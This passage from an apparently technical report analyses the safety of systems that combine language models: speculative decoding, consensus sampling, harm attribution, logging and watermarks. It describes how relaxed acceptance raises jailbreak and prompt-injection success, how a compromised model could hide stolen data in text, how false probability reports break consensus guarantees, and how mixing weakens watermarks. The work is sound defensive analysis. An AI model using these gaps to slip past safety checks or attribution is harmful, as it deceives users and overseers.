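Adding an anchor can even weaken a model's existing policy. When Alibaba's anchor guided Meta's safety-trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the judge's score on WildJailbreak fell from 62.2 to 52.0. Chawla and colleagues suspect that mixing disrupts the model's own reasoning about long, disguised requests. Both models had safety training, so an integrator might have expected the pair to be at least as safe as the better one.

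The anchor also guides only the start of the response. In AlignBeam's default setting, the main model writes everything from the seventh token onwards, and the judge can only choose among the three results. If a harmful request gets past the anchor, the response then depends on the main model's own safety policy, which may be minimal if that model is untuned or narrowly specialised.

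## Rules that let one model or a group decide

An anchor model usually makes a mixed system safer, but nothing guarantees it. Two other ways of combining models have proven guarantees. Speculative decoding reproduces one model's distribution exactly, whatever the other model proposes. Consensus sampling outputs only responses that several models could plausibly have generated, which keeps the risk within a fixed multiple of the safest members' average risk. Both guarantees depend on conditions that an integrator can violate, sometimes just by changing a speed setting.

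### Why an unsafe draft model doesn't change the output

Let $q(x)$ be the draft model's probability for token $x$ and $p(x)$ the target model's. The rule that Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, proposed for each position has three steps:

1. The draft model draws a token $x$ from its own distribution.
2. The software keeps $x$ with probability $\min(1, p(x)/q(x))$. It therefore always keeps tokens that the target rates at least as highly as the draft does.
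3. If the software rejects $x$, it draws a replacement from the positive part of $p - q$, rescaled to add up to one. Only tokens that the target rates more highly than the draft can come out of this draw.

Suppose the draft model would comply with a harmful request with probability 0.90 and the target with probability 0.02:

| | Comply | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Draft model's probability | 0.90 | 0.10 |
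| Target model's probability | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Chance of keeping a proposal | 0.022 | 1 |
| Proposed and kept | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Added by replacements | 0 | 0.88 |
| Final probability | 0.02 | 0.98 |

The software rejects nearly all of the draft model's compliant proposals and replaces each rejected one with a refusal. The output complies with probability 0.02, exactly the same as when the target model runs alone.

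The same cancellation works for any two distributions. The chance that the draft proposes $x$ and the software keeps it is $q(x) \times \min(1, p(x)/q(x))$, which equals $\min(p(x), q(x))$. Replacements add whatever is missing:

$$\min(p(x), q(x)) + \big[\,p(x) - \min(p(x), q(x))\,\big] = p(x)$$

The software checks the drafted tokens from left to right and discards everything after the first rejection. Each token therefore follows the target model's distribution given the text before it, and so does the whole reply.

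The time a draft model saves depends on the overlap between the two distributions, $\sum_x \min(p(x), q(x))$. This overlap is the probability of keeping a proposed token, and it equals 0.12 in the example. If the draft model proposes five tokens at a time, an overlap of 0.8 at every position would yield about 3.7 tokens per run of the target model, while an overlap of 0.12 would yield only about 1.1.

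Measurements by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* show the effect. When Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B drafted for Qwen3-8B, generation was 1.81 times as fast on maths questions but only 1.05 times as fast on jailbreak prompts. On their own, the small model resisted 19.5% of the jailbreaks and the large one 89.5%, so they probably disagreed about how to answer many of them.

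### Does the software follow the proof?

Even with a proof about the rule, the program that implements it can contain mistakes. Kadadekar (2026), in *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero*, looked for them in vLLM, a program for serving models. The core study used 16,783 samples from three pairs of small models, one from Meta's Llama 3.2 family and two from Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The prompts tested refusals, jailbreaks, social bias and truthfulness, with two knowledge tests as controls. All tests ran at temperature zero (greedy decoding), where a drafted token should be kept only if it is the target model's own first choice.

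Under the strict rule, 2,592 of 2,859 outputs (90.7%) were identical to what the target model wrote alone. Kadadekar attributes the differences in the rest to rounding, which varies slightly when a computer scores several tokens at once. Only ten of these differences changed an automatic safety rating.

In a separate experiment, Kadadekar made a draft model deliberately unsafe by training Llama 3.2 1B to prefer the worse answer in each of 12,800 pairs. Its refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 93% to 2%. But when this model drafted for the unmodified Llama 3.2 3B, the system refused 79% of such requests, the same as the 3B model alone. All 4,006 outputs matched those produced with the ordinary draft model.

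Those 4,006 comparisons are not independent, because they come from 953 prompts run under several settings. The perfect match is also slightly surprising. Turning on speculative decoding changed 9% of outputs through rounding, yet swapping in a very different draft model changed none, even though the swap would change how many tokens the software keeps after each run. Comparing the two draft models' acceptance rates would show whether the swap had taken effect.

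Changing the draft model had no measured effect on refusals. The largest effect in any matched comparison came from changing the number format used in the calculations. It was 0.024 on Cohen's $h$, a measure of the difference between two percentages, which corresponds to a fall from 79% to 78%. Values below 0.2 conventionally count as trivial.

The study has one author and covers only one version of vLLM, two model families and temperature zero, and all the drafts came from the target's own developer. It did not compare its run with a 70-billion-parameter target against that target running alone. Errors seem more likely when the software draws tokens at random, because it then has to calculate acceptance probabilities and draw replacements correctly. The proof covers random drawing, but these tests do not show that a given program does it correctly.

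### What relaxed acceptance lets through

The strict rule rejects many acceptable drafted tokens, such as harmless synonyms. Relaxed rules save time by keeping more of them. Leviathan and colleagues described a simple version that multiplies the draft model's probability for a token by a number $l$ between 0 and 1 before comparing it with the target model's. No token can then have more than $1/l$ times its probability under the target model.

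With $l = 0.1$, the software in the example keeps 22% of the draft's attempts to comply instead of 2.2%, so the system complies with probability 0.20, ten times the target's rate. In Leviathan and colleagues' translation test, the same setting doubled the speedup from 2.5 times to 5 times. The limit applies to each token separately, so the increases can multiply over several tokens.

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect on safety. They tested six relaxed methods, each over a range of settings from cautious to aggressive, at temperature zero. The targets were Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with much smaller drafts from the same developers. Prompt injections are instructions planted in a prompt to divert a model from its intended task. The percentages below convert the paper's average scores, which give the share of the gap between draft and target that each method preserved:

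| | Qwen alone | Strict | Relaxed | Llama alone | Strict | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful jailbreaks | 10.5 | 9.2 | 25.8 | 8.5 | 15.9 | 34.3 |
| Successful prompt injections | 18.0 | 24.7 | 41.7 | 17.0 | 18.3 | 35.9 |
| Correct maths answers | 93.0 | 93.0 | 90.1 | 82.0 | 81.0 | 78.5 |
| Correct programs | 85.4 | 83.0 | 79.6 | 70.1 | 68.3 | 65.0 |

Relaxing the rule more than doubled the number of successful jailbreaks and lowered the maths score by about 3 points. An integrator who tested only usefulness would see just the drop in maths, and might accept it for the extra speed.

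According to the proof, jailbreaks should succeed equally often under the strict rule and without speculative decoding. Against Llama, however, they succeeded 15.9% of the time under the strict rule and 8.5% of the time without speculative decoding, a difference of about 15 replies on 200 prompts. Rounding and an inconsistent judge model could explain some of the gap, but the implementation may also be faulty. The discrepancy is a reason not to rely on Kadadekar's result for other software.

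Safety suffers more than maths largely because of where the changes occur. Zhang and colleagues prove that the drop in any score is at most

$$\sum_t \mathrm{TV}_t \times I_t$$

where $\mathrm{TV}_t$ measures how far relaxed acceptance moves the distribution at position $t$ from the target's, and $I_t$ is the most that a single token there can change the final score. On jailbreaks, both quantities are largest at the first few tokens. A maths solution can go wrong at any step, so its sensitivity is spread more evenly.

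The proposed remedy, SecureSD, applies the strict rule to the opening tokens and the relaxed rule afterwards. For Qwen, one strict token restored jailbreak resistance to the target's level. Llama needed four, with almost no loss of speed. The tests also included prompts designed to get around the defence by making the model repeat the original question before turning to the attacker's instructions. With 12 strict tokens, these attacks succeeded against Qwen 39.5% of the time, compared with 58.5% under relaxed acceptance alone and 37.5% for the target alone.

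Common serving programs, including vLLM, support relaxed acceptance. A hosting company could turn it on to save money without telling the integrator, and neither the target model's developer nor the user would see any sign of it. The draft model's safety policy, which is irrelevant under the strict rule, would then affect what the user reads.

### Drafts from another developer

The proof doesn't require the two models to have anything in common. Leviathan and colleagues point out that even a draft model that picked tokens at random would leave the output distribution unchanged, although the drafts in their tests were mostly smaller models with the target's architecture.

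Different tokenizers no longer always prevent models from working together. *Accelerating LLM Inference with Lossless Speculative Decoding Algorithms for Heterogeneous Vocabularies* (2025) describes a method that converts a draft model's text into the target model's tokens and keeps them only where they exactly match what the target generates.

Getting enough speed to make the arrangement worthwhile is harder. *Alignment-Augmented Speculative Decoding with Alignment Sampling and Conditional Verification* (2025) notes that even a high-quality draft has a low acceptance rate if it doesn't match the target's distribution. Another developer's model may write an equally good answer in different words, and the strict rule would still reject much of it. Relaxed acceptance is therefore particularly tempting for pairs from different developers, but it would also bring in a second company's safety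 policy. Each of Zhang and colleagues' pairs came from a single developer, so it is unknown how much harm relaxed acceptance would do when the developers differ.

### How consensus sampling works

Speculative decoding is only as safe as its target model. An integrator with three models, one of which might be compromised, may not know which to choose as the target. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proposes a rule that doesn't require knowing which model to trust.

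The integrator has $k$ models and chooses two numbers: $s$, how many of them to assume are safe, and $R$, the maximum number of attempts. Each attempt works as follows:

1. The software picks one of the $k$ models at random, and that model writes a complete response.
2. Every model calculates how likely it would have been to write exactly that response, by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens.
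3. The software takes the average of the $s$ smallest probabilities and divides it by the average of all $k$. It outputs the response with a probability equal to this ratio.

If it has accepted nothing after $R$ attempts, it abstains, which means that it gives no answer.

The chance that an attempt ends with a particular response is the chance of drawing it, which is the average of all $k$ probabilities, times the acceptance ratio. The average of all $k$ cancels out, leaving the average of the $s$ smallest. For any response, this is no higher than the average over the $s$ safest models. Adding up over all harmful responses and over $R$ attempts gives

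$$P(\text{harmful}) \le R \times (\text{average risk of the } s \text{ safest models})$$

where a model's risk is its own probability of giving a harmful response to that prompt. The bound holds for every possible definition of "harmful", so the integrator doesn't have to supply one.

With $k = 3$, $s = 2$, $R = 10$ and an average risk of one in a million for the two safest models, the bound is one in 100,000, regardless of what the third model does. For example, the third model might always write one particular harmful response, which each of the others would write once in a million times. The two smallest probabilities average one in a million, and all three average about one third, so when the software draws that response, it accepts it about three times in a million. It draws the response in about a third of attempts, so the chance of returning it is one in a million per attempt. If the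 software picked a model at random and used its answer, the user would get the harmful response a third of the time.

### Why it judges whole responses

In consensus sampling, one model writes each candidate answer from start to finish, and the others affect only whether the user sees it. Two models that always refuse, but at different points, could together produce a harmful answer under token-level switching. Consensus sampling can never output that answer, because both models give the complete text a probability of zero.

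Kalai and colleagues were mainly concerned with harm that nobody can detect by reading the output. A compromised model could hide a stolen credit card number in the wording of an ordinary paragraph, or insert a subtle security flaw into a long program. Although each token may look normal, a model hiding a particular message gives the exact text that carries it a much higher probability than an uncompromised model would, and comparing the probabilities reveals the difference.

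The rule also limits the information that can leak this way to $\log_2(R+1)$ bits per response beyond what the safe models' own output would reveal, or about 3.5 bits at $R = 10$. The limit applies to each prompt separately, so an attacker who can send a thousand prompts might extract up to about 3,500 bits.

### When safe models rarely agree

More attempts make an answer more likely but also raise the limit on risk. If $Z$ is the chance that a single attempt produces an accepted response, the system abstains with probability $(1-Z)^R$. When more than half of the models are safe, $Z$ has a guaranteed minimum that depends on how much the safe models' distributions overlap. With three models, two of them safe and overlapping by 0.2, $Z$ is at least 0.1:

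| Attempts ($R$) | Harmful response, at most | Abstention, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 90% |
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 35% |
| 50 | 1 in 20,000 | 0.5% |

Kalai and colleagues prove that no other rule can lower both the abstention rate and the worst-case risk. But an overlap of 0.2 may be far too optimistic for text. Suppose two safe models would give the same answer, but at 50 points each model has to choose between two equally good wordings. Each time, Model A picks the first wording with 70% probability and Model B picks the second with 70% probability. The overlap is 60% for a single choice but about 0.3% for all 50 together. If the third model gives no probability to anything the other two would write, ten attempts end in abstention about 98% of the time.

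Real models may do somewhat better than this because a good model often continues in the style of the text so far, so the choices aren't independent. Still, the existing evidence is discouraging. According to Kalai and colleagues, experiments with the technique that this method extends found very little overlap even between models trained by identical methods. Vyas, Kakade and Barak published that technique in 2023 to stop models from reproducing copyrighted works. They combined models trained so that at most one had seen any given work, which makes a passage unlikely to be a copy if every model gives it a reasonably high probability.

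Models from different developers would presumably overlap even less, but they are also the least likely to share a hidden flaw, which is the main reason for combining them. Kalai and colleagues suggest steering all the models towards the distribution of one small, trusted model, for example by letting it write the text while the larger models supply short hints. An integrator could also multiply the acceptance ratio by $2^L$, up to a maximum of one. This makes abstention much rarer, but it also multiplies the bound by $2^L$. At $L = 10$, the bound in the example rises from one in 100,000 to about one in 100. The experiments by Kalai and colleagues used artificial distributions and image generation, so how often a chatbot built this way would answer remains untested.

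### Unsafe majorities and false probabilities

If every model would give a harmful answer, consensus sampling will probably give one too. This matters most for jailbreaks, because the same wording often works on many developers' models. Suppose each of the safe models gives a harmful answer to some jailbreak 8.5% of the time, which was Llama's average rate in Zhang and colleagues' tests. At $R = 10$ the bound is 85%, which is practically no protection.

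The method is better suited to guarding against backdoors, where an attacker has secretly trained a model to misbehave on a particular prompt. With $k = 3$ and $s = 2$, the attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in at least two models.

The proof also assumes that every reported probability is true. Suppose the third model again always writes the same harmful response, but the probability reported for that response is one in a million. All three reported probabilities are now equal, so the acceptance ratio is 1 and the software outputs the harmful response whenever it draws it. This happens on the first attempt a third of the time. An integrator that runs all the models on its own machines can calculate the probabilities itself. For a model behind an API, the integrator has to trust the probabilities it receives, if the API provides them at all.

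### Whose policy is in force

Under strict speculative decoding, the output follows the target's safety policy, including any weaknesses. The draft's developer bears almost no responsibility, even if its model proposed most of the words. If a harmful reply appears at temperature zero, an investigator can run the target alone on the same prompt. If the target gives the same reply, the cause lies in the target or its instructions; otherwise, the investigator should check rounding, the software and the acceptance setting. The "target" can itself be a combination of models, as in Mitchell and colleagues' version of proxy-tuning. The rule then faithfully reproduces the combination, and the investigator still has to determine who shaped it.

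Under consensus sampling, no single developer's policy determines the output. The outcome depends on $s$, which the integrator chooses but cannot prove correct. Suppose the integrator sets $s = 2$, assuming that at least two of the three models are safe, but two are compromised and always write the same harmful response. The average risk of the two safest models is then about 50%, and the bound on the output's risk is 500%, which guarantees nothing. The software would output the harmful response 99.9% of the time, with no sign that the assumption was wrong.

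With $s = 1$, the protection would hold even if only one model were safe, but any single model could make the system abstain by giving zero probability to everything the others write.

The choice of $s$ also determines the outcome when honest developers disagree. Suppose two of three models would answer a medical question in the same words, each with probability 0.5, while the third always refuses. At $s = 2$, the software accepts that answer 75% of the time when it comes up, so two developers can outvote the third. At $s = 1$, the third model's refusal blocks the answer. The integrator can justify its choice by testing each model separately and recording why it expects them to fail independently, but none of the developers has agreed to be outvoted.

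## Tracing a harmful output to the models behind it

After a mixed system produces a harmful text, an investigator can measure how much of the text each model supplied, or how much each model changed the chance of harm. The two measurements can give opposite results. Both require each model's token probabilities, which normally only the integrator can record. Without that record, the investigator has only the text and whatever statistical traces the models left in it.

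### How much of a token each member supplied

Under probability averaging, a token's combined probability is a sum with one term for each member. A member's share of token $y$ is its own term divided by the total:

$$\text{share}_i(y) = \frac{w_i \, p_i(y)}{\sum_j w_j \, p_j(y)}$$

Suppose a harmful answer takes two steps, beginning and continuing, and two equally weighted models go along with the request with these probabilities:

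| Step | Model A | Model B | Equal mix | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begin | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.31 | 3% | 97% |
| Continue | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.825 | 42% | 58% |

Model A supplied almost none of the opening but more than two fifths of what followed.

Fu and colleagues proved that averaging is equivalent to picking one member at random for each token, so a member's share is the probability that the software had picked that member, given the token that came out. If this system picked members at random, Model B would write both steps in 56% of the system's harmful answers. B would begin and A would continue in another 41%, and A would begin the remaining 3%.

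A log of the random picks names one member for each token, but the name partly reflects luck. In those 41% of cases, the log would name A as the source of the continuation, although B was even more likely to continue. The shares don't depend on the random picks, so they say more about how each model tends to behave. (With greedy decoding, a share shows only how much of the winning token's support came from each member.)

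Averaging the shares over a whole reply can mislead. If A supplied 3% of the first token and 42% of each of the next 199, its average share would be about 42%, even though A alone would have declined to begin the reply 98% of the time. Since many refusals depend on the opening words, an investigator should look mainly at the tokens where the reply could still have become a refusal.

### How much harm each member added

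Token shares don't show what would have happened without a member. For that, the investigator has to compare whole systems. In the example, the chance of a complete harmful answer is the product of the two steps:

| System | Probability of harm |
|---|---|
| No model | 0 |
| A alone | 0.02 × 0.70 = 0.014 |
| B alone | 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.570 |
| A and B mixed | 0.31 × 0.825 ≈ 0.256 |

A model's effect on harm depends on which other models are already in the system. Adding A to a system that ran only B would cut the harm by more than half, while adding B to a system that ran only A would make harm 18 times as likely.

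The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a group's joint gains, averages a member's effect over every order in which the members could join. If $v(S)$ is the probability of harm when only the members in $S$ take part, and $n$ is the number of members in the full set $N$, member $i$ receives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|! \, (n-|S|-1)!}{n!} \left[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \right]$$

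With two members there are only two orders, and each counts for half:

$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(0.014 - 0) + (0.256 - 0.570)\right] = -0.150$$

$$\phi_B = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(0.570 - 0) + (0.256 - 0.014)\right] = 0.406$$

The two values add up to the mixed system's 0.256. Model A supplied 42% of the token that continued the harmful answer, yet its value of −0.15 means that it made harm less likely on this measure. A's developer could accurately cite the second figure in its defense, while a critic could accurately cite the first against it.

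A's Shapley value is negative in the calculation above because removing A gives B all the weight. If a model that always refuses took the missing model's half of the weight instead, the probability of harm would be 0.30 × 0.475 ≈ 0.143 with only B left and 0.0035 with only A left. The Shapley values would then be 0.058 for A and 0.197 for B, so A would count as having added harm. An integrator can fairly credit A with reducing harm if the only alternative was to run B alone, but not if a stricter partner for B was available. Any such figure therefore means little without a statement of the alternative it assumes.

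The amount of testing is another problem. A pool of six models, like the larger pool in *Among Us*, has 63 possible combinations. Estimating a harm rate of about 0.256 to within two percentage points takes roughly 1,900 replies per combination, so testing all 63 would take about 120,000 replies, and someone would have to judge each one.

Under probability averaging, comparing combinations of models on one exact text takes little computation because no model has to run again. The investigator uses each member's recorded probability for every token to calculate the probability each combination would have given that token, then multiplies each combination's probabilities across the text. But the result is only the chance of that particular wording, so a member that would have given the same dangerous instructions in different words would appear to have contributed little.

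### When neither member is harmful alone

In the earlier case of two safe models that refuse at different points, each model alone has a harm probability of 0, but mixing them equally at each token raises it to 0.25. The Shapley calculation averages the harm probability a model adds when it joins an empty system (0) and when it joins the other model (0.25), so each model's share is 0.125.

Removing one model at a time would count the harm twice, because taking out either model eliminates all of it, so each would seem responsible for the full 0.25. The Shapley value avoids this, but it splits the harm equally because the example is symmetric. The split isn't evidence that either developer did anything wrong, since each model refuses when tested alone.

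To see what the combination rule contributed, the investigator can keep the models and weights the same and change only how often the software chooses between them:

| Case | One model chosen per answer | Mixed at each token | Change due to token-level mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models A and B from the running example | 0.292 | 0.256 | −0.036 |
| Two safe models | 0 | 0.25 | +0.25 |

In the running example, mixing at each token slightly reduced the harm. The main problem was Model B, which gives the harmful answer 57% of the time by itself. Both B's developer and the integrator could have found this with an ordinary test before the integrator gave B half the weight. With the two safe models, the mixing rule created all of the harm. The integrator chose that rule and was the only party able to test the combination.

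One could also count the mixing rule as a third participant in the Shapley calculation. The harm occurs only when both models and token-level mixing are present, so each of the three would receive 0.083. Each model's value would fall from 0.125 even though the system hasn't changed. Shapley values can organise the evidence about causes, but they don't determine who should count as a participant or whether a participant acted carelessly.

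### Why logit averaging has no token shares

Logit averaging multiplies the models' probabilities instead of adding them, so there is no clear way to say what fraction of a token's probability came from each model.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, but the terms don't give usable shares. In the running example, A's half-weighted contribution to beginning the harmful answer is −1.95 logits and B's is +0.20. The total of −1.74 corresponds to a probability of about 0.15. A's share of the total would be 112% and B's would be −12%. With more than two possible tokens, each contribution also depends on which alternative the token is compared with. A model may give "Sure" a much higher probability than "Sorry" but the same probability as "Well".

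The signed contributions still show that A's logits counted against the harmful opening, if one occurred. Investigators can also compare whole systems as before. With averaged logits, the mixed system completes the harmful answer with probability 0.129, and the Shapley values are −0.213 for A and 0.343 for B. The same approach works for proxy-tuning and FusionRoute, which also add logits, as long as the investigator removes the two small models in proxy-tuning together.

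### What a log has to hold

Recomputing any of these figures, or replaying the output, requires a record of the system as it was when it wrote the text. A sufficient log would contain:

- the exact version of every member, with its tokenizer and chat template, and of any router, judge or guard model
- the combination rule, the weights, any thresholds, the vocabulary mapping and the rule for stopping
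- the prompts as each member received them, including instructions hidden from the user
- the random seed, the temperature and any cut-off on unlikely tokens
- the software version and the number format used in the calculations
- for every token, each member's probability for it and, where relevant, which member the router picked or whether the target model accepted a draft

The integrator needs little space to store only the chosen tokens' probabilities. For a 500-token reply from two members, these are 1,000 numbers and take up about 4 kilobytes. The full distributions for the same reply would take up about 257 megabytes with Llama 3's vocabulary and two bytes per number. The chosen tokens' probabilities are enough to calculate token shares under probability averaging. Under logit averaging, the combined probability depends on every token in the vocabulary, so the investigator needs the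 full distributions or has to run the models again.

A random seed alone doesn't guarantee an exact replay, because rounding can change the output even at temperature zero, as it did in Kadadekar's tests. With recorded probabilities, an investigator can find the token where a replay diverges and check whether the difference is small enough to come from rounding.

Member models behind an API are harder to document. If a provider updates or withdraws a model, as it may, the recorded probabilities are the only evidence left of what that model contributed. Some providers never supply these probabilities. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari, 2025) reports that OpenAI's and Cohere's chat APIs return token probabilities, as does Google's for some models, but Anthropic's Claude API doesn't.

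The integrator also has an interest in what its log contains. It could deposit a cryptographic checksum of each entry with an outside party when it writes the entry. This would expose later changes, but not an entry that was false from the start. If the member models are downloadable, an investigator can check the entry by running them on the recorded text.

### Identifying a model from the text alone

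If no log exists, the investigator can look for signs of a particular model in the wording. Radvand and colleagues developed a statistical test that uses each token's surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a candidate model gave it. The test compares the text's average surprisal with the average expected from the model's own probability distributions. If the candidate wrote the text, the two averages should be close. If they differ by more than a chosen tolerance, the test attributes the text to another source.

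When the candidate models are known, another version attributes the text to the one that assigns it the highest probability. Radvand and colleagues proved that, if the candidates differ by some minimum amount, the probability of error falls exponentially as the text gets longer.

The list version was tested on 300-token continuations of news and Wikipedia passages, generated by four open models: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Falcon 7B and a 32B Qwen model. The test wrongly attributed a text to the model being examined at most 2% of the time. It missed that model's own texts at most 4% of the time in six of eight settings, but it missed 10% of Llama 3's Wikipedia continuations and 14% of its news continuations. In separate tests against human writing, with false alarms held to 1%, the single-model version recognised 72% to 100% of a model's texts.

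These attribution results don't cover token-level mixtures, because a single model continued each passage. Simple arithmetic suggests that the test could miss both contributors to a mixture or identify only the larger one. Suppose Model A's own texts have an expected surprise of 2.0 per token under A, and Model B's texts average 3.0 under A. An equal mixture would average about 2.5, which is 0.5 above the value expected for A. With a tolerance of 0.4, the test would rule out A, and if the figures for B are similar, it would rule out B too. If A had 90% of the weight, the gap would shrink to 0.1 and the test would attribute the whole text to A.

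Testing might work better on the mixed system as a whole. The theory applies to any source that assigns probabilities to the next token, including an average of several models' probabilities. An investigator who had the member models, the prompts and a good guess at the weights could treat the combination as one candidate model and test whether it produced the text. The same calculation would also give the token shares. But the investigator would need most of the information that a log would have contained.

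In their October 2026 fingerprinting study, *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues trained a classifier on the layout, grammar, vocabulary and meaning of finished text. It identified which of eight models, each from a different family, had written the text for 81% of responses, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. Accuracy was 56% after another model had paraphrased the responses and a program had removed formatting, punctuation and the words at the beginning and end.

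The study assumes that one model wrote each response and that this model is on the list. Its results are therefore no measure of performance on mixtures, where the classifier would still have to name a single source. Several of them nevertheless suggest that mixed systems would be difficult:

- For pairs of Llama models, accuracy was between 61% and 72%, where guessing would give 50%. Many experimental mixed systems use members from a single family.
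- When the task was to rewrite a supplied text, eight-way accuracy fell to 36%, because the prompt left the models less freedom in what to write.
- When Modarres and colleagues gave the classifier only 50 words of heavily altered text, it did better with the end of a response (about 27%) than with the beginning (about 22%).

The last result matters for systems such as AlignBeam, where the anchor guides only the opening. A fingerprint would probably point to the main model, even if the anchor's failure had let the harmful answer begin.

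Large general-purpose models can recognise the source of some texts without special training. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five such models could tell which of 34 models had written each of a set of stories, news articles and opinion pieces. The best, Claude Fable 5.2, named the right company for 99.8% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, but for only 35% of texts from the other eight companies. It identified the exact model 11% of the time.

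This pattern is unhelpful for mixed systems, because their integrators need access to the logits and so mostly need downloadable models. The three strongest detectors also attributed at least 89% of texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 to Anthropic's Claude. Desai and colleagues connect this with Anthropic's reports that Moonshot had trained models on Claude's outputs. An investigator who relied on such a result could accuse a developer whose model was never in the system.

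New model versions also cause attribution errors. *Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents ATLAS, a method that adapts one language model separately to the writing of five model families, then compares the probabilities that the adapted copies assign to each token. It caps each token's influence so that a few unusual words can't decide the result. Accuracy was 99.7% on familiar kinds of text from familiar model versions, 84% on newer versions, and 74% when the subject area was also new.

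ATLAS calculates evidence for each token but then averages it to choose one model family for the whole text. *Detecting LLM-Generated Tokens in Human–LLM Coauthored Text* (2026) aims to label each token as written by a person or a model. When models are mixed by averaging their probabilities, however, no token has a single author. Attribution could at best give each model's share, and a single finished text contains only the chosen tokens, not the probabilities behind them.

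Pooling many outputs from the same service would provide more evidence. *Zero-Shot Attribution for Large Language Models* (2025) attributes a collection of texts as a whole and allows for some of them to come from another model. This approach suits a service that switches models between replies, but it is less clear that it would help when every reply contains the same blend of models.

### What happens to watermarks

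A watermark is a statistical signal that software adds to text as a model writes it, so that somebody with the right key can detect it later. Text from a downloaded model usually has a watermark only if whoever runs the model adds one, so many mixed systems would produce text without one.

In the Gumbel-max scheme, the software uses a secret key and the preceding text to give each possible token $v$ a number $U_v$ between 0 and 1. It then chooses the token with the highest value of $\log(U_v)/p(v)$. Averaged over these numbers, each token is still chosen with its normal probability, but the chosen tokens tend to have high numbers. A detector with the key recomputes the numbers and checks whether the text's tokens have unusually high ones.

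Suppose every step offers two equally likely tokens. The number the watermark assigns to the chosen token averages 2/3 in watermarked text and 1/2 in other text. With a simple test based on the average, the expected difference reaches four standard errors after about 48 tokens. That rises to about 192 tokens if only half carry the watermark, because the software picks a second, unmarked model half the time, and to about 4,800 if only a tenth do. A model with a small weight could therefore go undetected in an ordinary reply.

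If each model has its own watermark, the watermarks can interfere with each other. *Linear Ensembles Wash Away Watermarks* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) found that detection became unreliable when a system averaged separately watermarked models, but a watermark shared by all the models remained detectable. *Lost in Overlap* (2024) had reported that two watermarks in the same text can hinder detection. Failing to find a developer's watermark is therefore weak evidence that its model wasn't involved.

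Detecting a watermark also doesn't reveal how much of the text carries it. *Optimal Estimation of Watermark Proportions in Hybrid AI-Human Texts* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for one common type of watermark, the share can't be worked out from the detector's usual evidence. In this type, a key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, and the software favours the green ones. If half of all tokens would be green by chance, a text with 60% green tokens could carry a strong watermark (90% green) in a quarter of it or a weaker one (70% green) in half of it.

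For the Gumbel-max scheme, estimating the share of watermarked tokens is possible in principle, because the numbers it assigns to tokens contain more information than a count of green tokens, but it can take a great deal of text. Chai and Wang (2026), in *Sample Complexities of Estimating Gumbel–Max Watermark Proportions*, studied texts in which each token either carries the watermark or doesn't, without assuming that the investigator knows the model's probabilities. If their estimator uses only the chosen tokens' numbers and the most likely token can have a probability of up to 90%, halving the estimator's guaranteed error bound takes about 35 times as much text. This is a worst-case guarantee, and typical texts may be easier. Both studies concern text that people and models wrote together. Mixing two models with different next-token distributions would complicate the estimate further.

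Different tokenizers add another source of error. According to *ByteMark* (2026), detection of a token-based watermark falls nearly to chance when the detector uses the wrong tokenizer. An investigator who doesn't know which tokenizer to use can try several, but each attempt adds a chance of a false alarm. With ten independent attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate each, the overall rate is almost 10% unless the investigator corrects for the number of attempts. If the models in a mixed system use different tokenizers, there may be no single tokenizer that matches how the system built the text.

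Watermarking works better when the integrator designs it into the whole system. Earlier work proved that a speculative decoding system can't always keep both the strongest watermark and the highest acceptance rate for drafted tokens. *Improving the Trade-off Between Watermark Strength and Speculative Sampling Efficiency* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) gets around this limit by measuring watermark strength differently and letting key-based numbers also determine which drafted tokens the software accepts. In the paper's experiments, this made watermarks easier to detect without reducing efficiency. *Watermarkable Multi-Draft Speculative Sampling via Poisson Processes* (2026) develops watermarking for systems that check several drafts at once, and finds the expected trade-off in earlier methods.

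Even a well-designed watermark only works if the text is somewhat unpredictable. He et al. prove that a watermark's strength can't exceed the entropy of the next-token distribution, which measures how uncertain the choice is. Under their formula, limiting the chance of a false alarm to one in a million takes at least 20 tokens if every choice is between two equally likely options, and about 250 if one option always has a probability of 99%. A short reply in standard wording may therefore be untraceable.

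A single watermark for the whole system would identify the integrator's service, but it wouldn't distinguish between the member models, because they would all share it. An investigator who found the watermark would know to request the integrator's log.

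## What API terms and model licences allow

Most token-level mixing requires access that is available for only some models, as does keeping the log that would make the mixing traceable. Anyone who downloads a model can read and change all its logits. For a model behind an API, the developer decides what customers can see and control, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all restricted this for their newer models. Contract terms also limit what customers may do with the access they have.

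### What closed models still offer

Depending on the method, an integrator may need to see a member model's next-token probabilities, raise or lower the logits of particular tokens, or have the model continue a reply that another model began. The last of these is called prefilling, because the customer fills in the start of the model's answer.

According to OpenAI's API reference page, *Create chat completion*, customers can request the log-probabilities of up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position of an answer. They can also add a bias between −100 and 100 to the logits of chosen tokens, and the extreme values effectively ban or force a token. The page lists no option for prefilling. Support for these features varies by model, particularly among newer reasoning models, which work through a problem in hidden text before they answer.

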